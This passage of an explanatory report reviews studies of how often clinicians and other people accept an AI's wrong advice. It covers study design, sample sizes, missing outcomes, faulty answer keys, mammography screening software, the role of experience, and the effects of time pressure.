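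An experiment with a real AI can have the same gap. In the hotel-review study, the AI made the errors itself, but Schemmer and colleagues set how often participants saw them. The AI was right on 86% of reviews, but the researchers chose which reviews to show so that it was wrong on half of them. Raees and Papangelis found that seven of the 22 experiments in their review used a simulated AI.

Planted errors are still useful because an experimenter can randomly assign right or wrong advice to the same case, which separates the influence of the advice from the effect of shared difficulty. Researchers can also combine the acceptance rates from such an experiment with the AI's error rates in real use. Suppose people accept 40% of planted errors on routine scans and 50% on hard ones, and the AI's error rates are 5% and 30% respectively. If 20% of scans are hard, the covariance between the acceptance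 and error rates is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.004, or 0.4% of all decisions.

This combination works only if planted errors are about as noticeable as real ones. A supervisor may invent mistakes that are too obvious, such as a tumour marked on the wrong organ, while the AI's own mistakes may involve the same faint shadows that confuse the staff. If a trial contains far more errors than ordinary work, people may also become more suspicious than usual and accept less of the AI's output.

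### Designing a study

A study that measures both halves of the question could run as follows:

1. Define the conditions in advance, using features such as the scanner model, the image quality or the time available. If "hard" simply means that the AI got the case wrong, its error rate on hard cases is 100% by definition.
2. Ask people for an answer before they see the AI's output.
3. Show them the system's own outputs, including its own errors, and record their final answers.
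4. Establish the right answers without relying on the AI or on the participants.
5. In each condition, count how often the person was right at first, how often the AI was right, and how often the final answer was right, in every combination.
6. Estimate the error rate from all the outputs and the acceptance rate from the wrong ones, each with a confidence interval. Then calculate the covariance, weighting each condition by its share of real work.

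Schoeffer and colleagues note that asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer may anchor them to their first guess, and that people in many workplaces do not commit to an answer first. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure, so their acceptance rates may not carry over to workplaces where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start. A study could measure how much asking for a first answer changes people's reliance by asking only a random half of its participants for one and comparing the final answers of the two halves.

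A questionnaire is much cheaper but doesn't measure the same thing. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reported reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. Helping people judge their own performance may not be enough to protect them from the AI's errors. In a logical-reasoning study that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their performance to judge it better, but it made no clear difference to how often their final answers were correct when the AI was wrong.

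### How many errors a study needs

The number of participants matters less than the number of wrong outputs they see. To compare acceptance rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the approximate number of wrong-advice decisions in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 40% and 50% requires 385 wrong-advice decisions in each condition. If the AI is wrong on 5% of routine scans and 30% of hard ones, people would have to read about 7,700 routine scans and 1,300 hard ones to reach that number. Detecting a difference between 45% and 50% requires about 1,560 wrong-advice decisions in each condition. A study of correct resistance needs even more, since it can use only cases where the AI was wrong and the person's initial answer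 was right.

These totals are why experimenters plant errors or select cases the AI got wrong. Selecting real errors is a reasonable way to estimate how often people accept them, as long as the error rates come from a representative set of cases.

The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, but they rarely are. Some people accept nearly everything, so ten decisions by one person provide less information than one decision by each of ten people. If every participant makes five wrong-advice decisions and any two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 385 decisions needed become 539 (385 × 1.4). Repeating the same errors across participants can cause a similar problem. If 1,000 people all see the same five wrong outputs, the study has 5,000 decisions but only five examples of how the AI fails, and one unusually convincing mistake could largely determine the result.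 Each participant in the art and dermatology studies saw only five cases with wrong advice.

An interval for the covariance should account for the same people and the same cases appearing more than once in the data. One way is to repeatedly draw random samples of people and cases and recalculate the covariance each time. If the AI made few errors, even the sign of the covariance may be uncertain. If a hospital finds 40 wrong AI readings of hard scans and its staff accepted half of them, the true acceptance rate is probably between about 35% and 65%.

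### Missing outcomes

Records from everyday use contain real errors at their real frequency, but they often lack the right answer, especially for the errors that people accepted. If an AI misses a tumour and the radiologist overrules it, the patient has a biopsy and the hospital learns that the AI was wrong. If the radiologist agrees with the AI, the patient goes home and the hospital may not discover the error for years.

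This can reverse the result. Assume that the AI misses 100 tumours on routine scans and 100 on hard ones, that the hospital discovers every miss the radiologist overrules, and that accepted misses on hard scans take longer to come to light:

| | Routine scans | Hard scans |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the radiologist overrules, all discovered | 60 | 40 |
| Misses she accepts | 40 | 60 |
| Accepted misses the hospital discovers | 32 | 15 |
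| True acceptance rate | 40% | 60% |
| Acceptance rate in the records | 32 of 92 (35%) | 15 of 55 (27%) |

Her true acceptance rate is higher on hard scans, but the records make it look lower. They also understate the AI's error rate, especially on hard scans. To correct this, the hospital could follow up a random sample of patients whom both the AI and the radiologist cleared. If it followed up one in ten, each error it found among them would count ten times in the estimate. Most logs also omit what the radiologist thought before she saw the AI's reading, so even complete outcome data would not show how much the AI influenced her.

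### When the answer key is wrong

Hard cases are also the ones on which experts are most likely to get the reference answer wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to get several wrong. The researchers then consulted the experts who had supplied those problems and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected the solutions, all these answers proved right, and the agent's final score was 49 out of 50.

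Other physics tests have had bigger faults. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to audit six of these tests. On the three that drew on public exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 answers marked wrong and attributed 148 to a flawed question, a wrong answer key or a grading error. One grader gave no credit for a correct formula because the same quantity was written in a different form in the key. On another test, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the researchers corrected the grading and removed flawed questions.

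Faulty answer keys can make deference and error seem to rise together when they don't. Suppose an AI answers 100 hard questions and gets 90 right, but 20 of those right answers are marked wrong because of mistakes in the key. The AI then appears to make 30 errors instead of 10. If people accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, they accept 16 of the 20 mismarked answers and 4 of the 10 real errors. They therefore appear to accept 20 of 30 errors, or 67%, instead of 40%. If they also accept 40% of errors on easy questions, where the key is sound, the apparent rise in acceptance from easy to hard questions comes entirely from the faulty key.

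*PHYRD* (2026), another physics test, sensibly requires checking both the AI's answer and the reference solution whenever they disagree, before recording an error. This misses mistakes that the AI and the answer key share. For four of its six tests, the audit by Ansari and colleagues covered only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by one model, so it could not catch wrong answers marked correct under the key. A study of reliance should therefore also recheck a random sample of outputs marked correct.

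Sometimes there is no answer key. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which uses AI models to judge answers to 82 unsolved research questions, warns that the judges may make the same errors and that their agreement does not show how often they are wrong. Similarly, the same shadow on an ambiguous scan can mislead a whole panel of radiologists. A biopsy or a later scan gives better evidence. Where neither exists, researchers can recalculate the covariance between deference and error under each plausible answer to see whether its sign changes.

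## Do clinicians follow AI more on the hard cases where it errs?

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, who built the breast-screening model, also had data from a real trial. Fifty professional readers had judged the same 180 mammograms twice, once with computer prompts and once without. Sixty of the patients had cancer. The prompts came from R2 ImageChecker, a product from the late 1990s that marked suspicious areas. The team that ran the trial found that, on average, the prompts did not significantly change how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy patients they recalled for more tests.

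An average like that can hide opposite effects, and Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) looked for them in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without prompts, so a cancer that 30 of the 50 readers missed had a difficulty of 0.6. They defined a reader's skill as the share of cancers the reader recalled without prompts minus the share of healthy patients recalled. Skill scores ran from 0.37 to 0.76, on a scale where recalling everybody would score 0 and making no mistakes would score 1.

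They then estimated how likely a reader of a given skill was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without prompts, and plotted the difference. The plot suggested cut-offs between the readers and cancers for which prompts seemed to help and those for which they seemed to hurt:

| | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Software marked the cancer | 82% | 27% |
| 44 less skilled readers recalled it without prompts | 90% | 29% |
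| 6 most skilled readers recalled it without prompts | 92% | 40% |
| Reported effect of prompts | +1.6 points (less skilled readers) | −14.5 points (most skilled readers) |

The software clearly did worse on the cancers that people found hard, marking 4 of the 15 difficult cancers and 37 of the 45 others. Only the readers' results determined which cancers counted as difficult, so this difference isn't true by definition. These counts add up to 41 marked cancers, while Povyakalo and colleagues elsewhere report 45 marked cancers, but a discrepancy of four is too small to close the gap.

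The evidence on the readers is much weaker. The gain of 1.6 points is about 32 more correct decisions out of nearly 2,000, and the loss of 14.5 points is about 13 fewer out of 89. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cut-offs after seeing the plot, which makes a striking subgroup easy to find. They also chose the six best readers by their scores without prompts, and luck probably raised some of those scores. Lucky readers would tend to do worse in the other session whatever the software did. They thought this explanation unlikely because skill scores had no significant correlation with the share of cancers a reader caught, but the p-value was 0.08, which hardly rules out luck.

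The best readers also may not have been deferring to the software at all. Povyakalo and colleagues analysed the cancers the software had marked separately from those it had missed, and found no significant effect of prompts in either group. In their fitted model, the most skilled reader's steepest drop was on cancers the software had marked correctly, which trusting a faulty prompt cannot explain.

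A sounder comparison uses interval cancers, which screening had missed and were found later. The patients' histories, rather than the readers' results in the trial, defined these cases as hard. The software missed 11 of the 20 interval cancers but 4 of the 40 cancers that screening had caught. The six best readers recalled 12 percentage points fewer of the interval cancers with prompts than without them (95% confidence interval 1 to 22), though this result still depends on the same six people.

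### How much of the link was there already

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, took all 50 readers from this trial together and compared how often they missed the cancers that the software had marked and the ones it had not:

| | Software marked the cancer (45) | Software missed it (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers missed it without prompts | 14.0% | 57.1% |
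| Readers missed it with prompts | 12.4% | 59.4% |

When readers saw the software's prompts, their miss rate was 47 percentage points higher for cancers the software had missed than for those it had marked, which makes $t$ in Strigini and colleagues' model 0.47. But the difference was still 43 points in the session without prompts, when the software could not have influenced them, so nearly all of the apparent dependence came from cancers that were hard for both the readers and the software to detect.

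The prompts do seem to have some influence beyond that. On cancers that the software had missed, readers went from right to wrong with prompts 89 times and from wrong to right 73 times. On cancers that it had marked, they went from right to wrong 113 times and from wrong to right 147 times. Alberdi and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.03 for the difference. Their test treated the decisions as independent, but the same readers and cancers recur throughout, so the evidence is probably weaker than that. Overall, the gains and losses almost cancelled out, and the share of cancers that readers missed went from 24.7% to 24.2%.

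### When the software marks nothing

Fifteen missed cancers were too few to study the software's failures closely. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers from the original trial read the cases with prompts and caught only 52% of the cancers. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, but this result was so poor that they showed the same cases without prompts to 19 other readers, who caught 68%.

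Six experienced readers then re-examined the cancers, and their answers suggested that six were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, the figures were 61% with prompts and 73% without. The gap depended on how the software had failed:

| | With prompts | Without prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marked the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| Software marked only other areas (9) | 55% | 67% | 12 points |
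| Software marked nothing (5) | 33% | 54% | 21 points |

The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. The readers with prompts did worse even on cancers that the software had marked (top row), although that difference was not statistically significant. If they did worse there because they were weaker readers to begin with, misplaced marks lowered their performance by about 3 points and missing marks by about 12.

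An absent mark matters so much because the software put about two marks on the average case, most of them false, so an unmarked film was unusual and reassuring. That reassurance was often justified. In the original trial, readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of healthy patients with unmarked films when they read without prompts, and 9.7% when they could see that the software had marked nothing. The same reassurance does harm when the patient has a cancer that the software failed to mark.

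The software's makers intended it only to draw readers' attention to areas of a film, which the readers would then judge for themselves. But researchers who watched readers at work heard one remark, "This is a case where without the prompt I'd probably let it go", and saw others treat the absence of a mark as evidence that a patient was healthy. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed ambiguous features and relied on the missing mark to decide about them. If so, deference would rise with ambiguity, because a reader who can see an obvious tumour doesn't need the software to decide.

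The other possibility is that people search a film less thoroughly when the AI has marked nothing on it. Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence of this, but a newer eye-tracking study did. Sánchez (2026) describes the experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. With the prompts, the median share they caught of the cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39%. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors, so the drop is little help in estimating how many more cancers a screening service would miss.

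A Swedish trial gives a better idea of that. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two people read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. If readers had missed many cancers they would otherwise have caught because the AI didn't flag them, more cancers should have surfaced between screenings. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but the difference was not significant. Readers may still have missed some cancers this way, because the AI's extra detections could have offset those misses in the totals.

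### Does experience protect doctors?

The best-known experiment on wrong AI advice in medicine is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Its 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

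| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well. When they were wrong, the most experienced group did about twice as well as the others but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without the AI. Sánchez also notes that a system in clinical use would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, as it was in this study.

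A smaller experiment gives a cleaner estimate of the influence of wrong advice, because different people judged the same case with right and with wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 fictional breast-imaging reports with the help of ChatGPT. Each report had two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with a badly wrong estimate. They randomly assigned 20 radiology residents to one of two sets of versions. Early-stage residents chose the right next step for the patient 77.3% of the time with a right estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were about equally accurate with either (90.7% and 89.3%).

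Clinicians at different career stages also responded differently to a real system's mistakes in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026). When the software was wrong, clinicians still in training got none of four decisions right, and those who had finished got four of six right. There were only ten such decisions, on two cases. In one of these cases, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested otherwise, and four of the six clinicians who saw its suggestion gave the wrong answer.

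*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) had a much larger sample. It tested how well 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 photographs of eardrums. The participants chose between three diagnoses for each photograph, then went through the photographs again with invented AI diagnoses, 18 of them right and 3 wrong. Hedman and colleagues concluded that the wrong suggestions had not misled the most experienced doctors, who had at least 11 years of clinical work.

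Wrong advice also misled the most experienced doctors. The study measured automation bias by dividing the number of right answers that people gave up after wrong advice by the number they kept, and it counted only a ratio above 1 as a sign that the AI had misled them. The most experienced group's ratio was 0.9, which means they still gave up about 47% of their right answers. Medical students, whose ratio was 1.4, gave up about 58%. The experienced doctors remained more accurate than the students mainly because they started out more accurate. Their accuracy on the three photographs fell from 56% to 36%, while the students' fell from 35% to 17%.

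Regular use of AI may also weaken the skill that experienced doctors rely on to catch its mistakes. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their centres introduced an AI detector, they found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without it. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as a change in patients.

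None of this yet links deference to AI error, because it concerns differences between doctors rather than between cases. There would be a link if less experienced doctors handled more of the cases that the AI gets wrong, as might happen at a small hospital whose scanners differ from those the AI was trained on. A link could also arise within one doctor's work, since a specialist with 20 years of practice may have seen a rare tumour only twice.

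### Do doctors defer more on ambiguous cases?

Hedman and colleagues came close to testing this by accident, because the three photographs they paired with wrong advice were unusually hard. Before seeing any AI diagnosis, participants got 41% of them right, compared with 67% of the others, and their average confidence was 3.2 out of 6, compared with 4.0 for the others. With the wrong advice, their accuracy on those three fell to 25%.

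Participants gave 777 final answers on the three hard photographs, and 585 were wrong. In 411 of these cases (about 70%), the participant had already been wrong before seeing the AI's diagnosis. In the other 174, the participant changed a right answer to a wrong one, which happened to 54% of the initially right answers. The wrong advice evidently did harm, though some of those changes had nothing to do with the AI, because participants also dropped 9% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them. Since every planted error was on a hard photograph, we can't tell whether people would have resisted wrong advice better on an easy one.

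Dusunceli Atman and colleagues planted errors in five benign, five intermediate and five malignant cases. The odds that a resident followed a wrong estimate were about twice as high for intermediate cases as for malignant ones, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.81 to 5.04, so the study can neither establish nor rule out a sizeable effect. Early-stage residents' share of correct management decisions fell most on malignant cases, from 92% to 48%, compared with a fall from 64% to 40% on intermediate cases.

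In one study, by contrast, the model tended to fail on the examinations that people found easier. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-ray examinations of the arm and hand, using a real model that made its own mistakes. Before they saw the model's output, participants were right 49% of the time on examinations the model got right and 62% of the time on those it got wrong.

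Following a model like that mainly when unsure would do relatively little damage. After seeing all of its output, participants scored 63% where it was right and 58% where it was wrong. Its errors seemed to affect students more than qualified radiographers, with losses of about 10 points and 4 points respectively. Students were also more likely to report that its diagnosis had changed their minds (33% against 19%). The study had only 21 examinations, and Rainey and colleagues did not analyse difficulty. Participants also judged single images at first and whole examinations at the end, so the before-and-after comparison is rough. Still, the pattern seen with the old mammography software may not hold for every clinical AI.

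### From diagnosis to treatment

Doctors can resist an AI's diagnosis and still let it influence how they manage the patient. In the breast-imaging experiment, a wrong AI risk estimate lowered the share of correct BI-RADS ratings from 72.7% to 62.0%, though this drop was not quite significant. It lowered the share of correct management decisions from 84.0% to 67.3%. When the AI was wrong, residents who had chosen the right BI-RADS category still followed its estimate in their management decision 19.4% of the time. Residents chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

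Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees use the AI's number for reassurance when they have to act on a diagnosis. The residents had some sense of which estimates were wrong, since their median confidence was 2 out of 5 in the wrong estimates and 4 in the right ones. A hospital that records only whether doctors agree with an AI's diagnosis could therefore miss much of the AI's influence.

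The same may apply to uncertain cases generally. A doctor can express doubt in a diagnosis, for example by calling a lump "probably benign", but eventually has to decide whether to order a biopsy. An AI's estimate may matter most in that decision. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the gap between diagnosis and management could have other causes, including how the researchers scored the two tasks.

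### Physicians and language models

The problem is more serious with language models because they offer a whole line of reasoning, which takes longer to check than a mark on a film. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model if they wished. Some received the model's ordinary suggestions. The others received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors for three of the six cases, and they reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which clearly didn't make them immune to the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

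In another trial, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done much better on these cases by relying on it more. The researchers suggested that some physicians had asked it poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but didn't test either explanation.

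The two results are compatible because people who struggle to tell good advice from bad can accept serious errors in some cases and reject excellent answers in others. They may also treat AI advice much as they treat human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by similar amounts whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

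Both trials compared groups of physicians and not kinds of case, so neither can show whether physicians defer more where a model errs more.

### Where clinical AI loses accuracy

Moving a model to a new hospital is one of the best-documented causes of lower AI accuracy. The model that Rainey and colleagues used did well on test images from the same collection as its training data. They then tested it on 21 examinations picked at random from an Australian hospital's records. It was right on 12, and it gave one of its wrong answers with 99.3% confidence. Nine of the 21 showed an injury or disease, so it would have scored as well by calling every examination normal. With so few examinations, its true accuracy there could be anywhere from about 34% to 78%, but even 78% would be poor for a tool that people are meant to consult.

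Hospitals can use a weak model for a long time without noticing. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the septic patient higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A doctor who sees one alert at a time is unlikely to work out these error rates.

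Errors can also concentrate in one group of patients. Another algorithm in Sánchez's review selected people for extra care by predicting their medical costs, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Health services had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation, predicting illness instead of costs raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, and nothing in an individual patient's score would have alerted a doctor to the error.

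Poor images probably matter too, though the evidence is thin. In the 2004 mammography study, the software missed all six cancers that were probably invisible on the films, and most of the expert judges rated five of those six films as technically poor. Alberdi and colleagues selected cases based on the software's failures, so this can't show how much more often it fails on poor films.

Doctors can see some of these causes but not others. A doctor can tell that a film is blurred, but a faulty sepsis score may look like any other, so doctors can keep deferring to the AI at the same rate while its error rate rises.

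### Which studies measure both halves

| | Did the AI make its own errors? | AI error rate by kind of case? | Effect on clinicians by kind of case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Povyakalo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with cut-offs chosen afterwards |
| Alberdi and colleagues, 2004 | Yes, in selected cases | No | Only by how the software failed |
| Rainey and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Leroy and colleagues | Yes, in selected cases | No | No |
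| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Hedman and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues | No | No | No |

Only the 50-reader mammography trial measured both clinicians' deference and the AI's accuracy by case difficulty. Its software is more than two decades old, and a third of its patients had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Rainey and colleagues recorded what a second test would need, including people's answers before they saw a real model's advice, but 21 examinations are too few to divide by difficulty.

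The mammography trial at least indicates how large the effect could be. The software missed 55% of the interval cancers and 10% of the others, and interval cancers made up a third of the total. The covariance is ⅔ × ⅓ × 0.45, or 0.10, multiplied by the gap in acceptance rates between the two groups. If readers accepted the software's misses 30 percentage points more often among interval cancers than among the others, the covariance would add 3 percentage points to the share of all cancers that both the reader and the software missed. Judging by the results without prompts, most of that gap would come from cancers that the readers would have missed anyway.

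## Does time pressure or an emergency make people defer more?

Doctors may also lean on an AI because they are short of time, whether or not the case is hard. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

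The AI was a real model that made its own mistakes. It was very accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the others, partly because its training images came from only one of the three collections used in the test. Even so, the AI's help reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one.

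Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases where the AI did harm using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), the expert had been correct alone but became incorrect with the AI, whose own estimate was also incorrect. Half of these cases occurred under the countdown. But the experts gave the AI more weight when they were rushed (0.48, against 0.41 without the countdown), and their average error in the overturned cases was larger (27.8 points, against 19.4).

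More weight on the AI need not produce more overturned judgments. Suppose that 15% of the cells in an image are tumour cells and the cut-off is 25%. An expert first estimates 18%, and the AI estimates 60%. If she moves 41% of the way towards the AI's estimate, she ends at 35%, and if she moves 48% of the way, she ends at 38%. Both answers are above the cut-off, so each counts as one overturned judgment, although the second is further from the truth. The extra weight would change the count only if the AI's estimate were between about 33% and 35%, because she would stay below the cut-off at either weight if it were lower and cross it at either weight if it were higher.

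The extra weight probably doesn't explain all of the larger errors, though. It adds 3 points in this example and could add at most 7, while the average error in overturned cases grew by 8.4. Chance may account for much of that growth. With only 19 cases on each side, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points smaller to 21 points larger under time pressure. Although the counts are equal, the true rates could also differ by about four percentage points in either direction.

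Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with it. The 560 estimates also include those on which the AI was right, so 7% is not an acceptance rate.

The increase in weight is the best-supported result. A second measure of how far each expert moved towards the AI rose from an average of 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown (p = 0.017).

### Why other experiments disagree

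*Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (Rice, Hughes and colleagues, 2008) also found that people depended more on an automated aid when time was short. In a follow-up, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task, and those with less time again depended more on the aid. Their greater dependence improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

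Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Rosbach and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people rely less on an aid under time pressure. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, report that its participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Both accounts could be true, because people who rely less on an aid can still accept many of its errors.

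In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices had either 5 or 10 seconds to look for a gun or knife in each bag, using a mouse to uncover the X-ray a small piece at a time. For half of the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether there was a weapon. People with 5 seconds were less accurate than people with 10 (83.7% against 90.4%), but they showed no sign of depending more on the aid.

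Participants in Rieger and colleagues' experiment had little reason to defer to the aid, since they were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% of the time with it. Rieger and colleagues note that Rice's experiments had much stricter time limits, and that their own aid was only moderately reliable and their task fairly easy. A deadline may therefore increase dependence mainly when it leaves people clearly worse than the machine. That would be a sensible response and would explain both sets of results, but nobody has varied all of these factors in one experiment.

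The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is shortened. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. Giving people less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on the AI, perhaps because keeping an answer is quicker than rethinking it, while giving them less time before the first answer had no consistent effect.

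*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) varied the time available only in the first stage, when 129 participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the photographs disappeared, participants decided from memory whether the faces belonged to the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. They changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs after a 2-second look and on 14.8% after a 10-second look. This doesn't prove that they became more deferential, because they also made more mistakes after a shorter look, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more answers to change.

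The system's errors are more informative, but each participant saw only two of them at each time limit. Time pressure did not significantly increase the drop in accuracy that these errors caused, but rushed participants had fewer right answers to begin with. The drop was 31% of the initially right answers at the 10-second limit, 45% at 5 seconds and 44% at 2. This hints that people resist the system's errors less under pressure, but the data come from only six pairs of faces, and Hua and colleagues did not test whether the percentages differed by more than chance.

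Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, found a clearer effect in a task where people chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants caught fewer of the aid's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25.

| | Time allowed | What checking the advice involved | Effect of less time |
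|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds or no limit | Judging the mix of cells by eye | More weight on the AI, no more overturned judgments |
| Rice and colleagues, 2009 | Stricter limits than in the 2021 luggage study | Searching an image for a target | More dependence |
| Rieger and Manzey, 2022 | 4.5 or 9 seconds | Searching an X-ray | Less reliance, according to Rosbach and colleagues |
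| Rieger and colleagues, 2021 | 5 or 10 seconds | Uncovering an X-ray piece by piece | No detectable change |
| Hua and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to look | Impossible, as the photographs had gone | More changed answers, unclear effect on accepted errors |
| Tatasciore and Loft | 12 or 25 seconds | Comparing the available vehicles | Fewer errors caught |

The effort of checking doesn't explain the pattern by itself. Searching an X-ray through a small window takes a lot of effort, yet people in that study did not rely on the aid more when they had half as much time.

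### Showing the advice before or after people answer

Swaroop and colleagues tested whether the order matters. Their participants solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people worked with a timer that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, though they could go over it. In the main experiment, with 316 people, each person worked either with or without the timer throughout:

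| | Without timer | With timer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's advice shown first** | | |
| Gave the same answer as the AI when it was wrong or inferior | 41% | 59% |
| Average score | 77% | 74% |
| Time per puzzle | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| **Person answers first, then sees the advice** | | |
| Gave the same answer as the AI when it was wrong or inferior | 36% | 44% |
| Average score | 79% | 76% |
| Time per puzzle | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |
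| **No AI** | | |
| Average score | 66% | 51% |
| Time per puzzle | 86 seconds | 44 seconds |

The timer clearly increased agreement with faulty advice when people saw the advice before answering. The effect was smaller and less certain when they had to answer first. Some of the agreement among people who saw the advice first may be coincidence, because they gave no earlier answer to show whether they would have made the same mistake on their own.

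The extra reliance looks better in light of the scores. Under the timer, scores fell by 15 points for people without an AI but by only 3 for people with one. People who saw the AI's advice before answering accepted more faulty recommendations under pressure, but they scored about as well as those who answered first, and they finished each puzzle 14 seconds sooner. Accepting more faulty advice to save time could be a good trade for a doctor with a queue of patients, but it would be a bad one if the doctor's main job was to catch the AI's errors.

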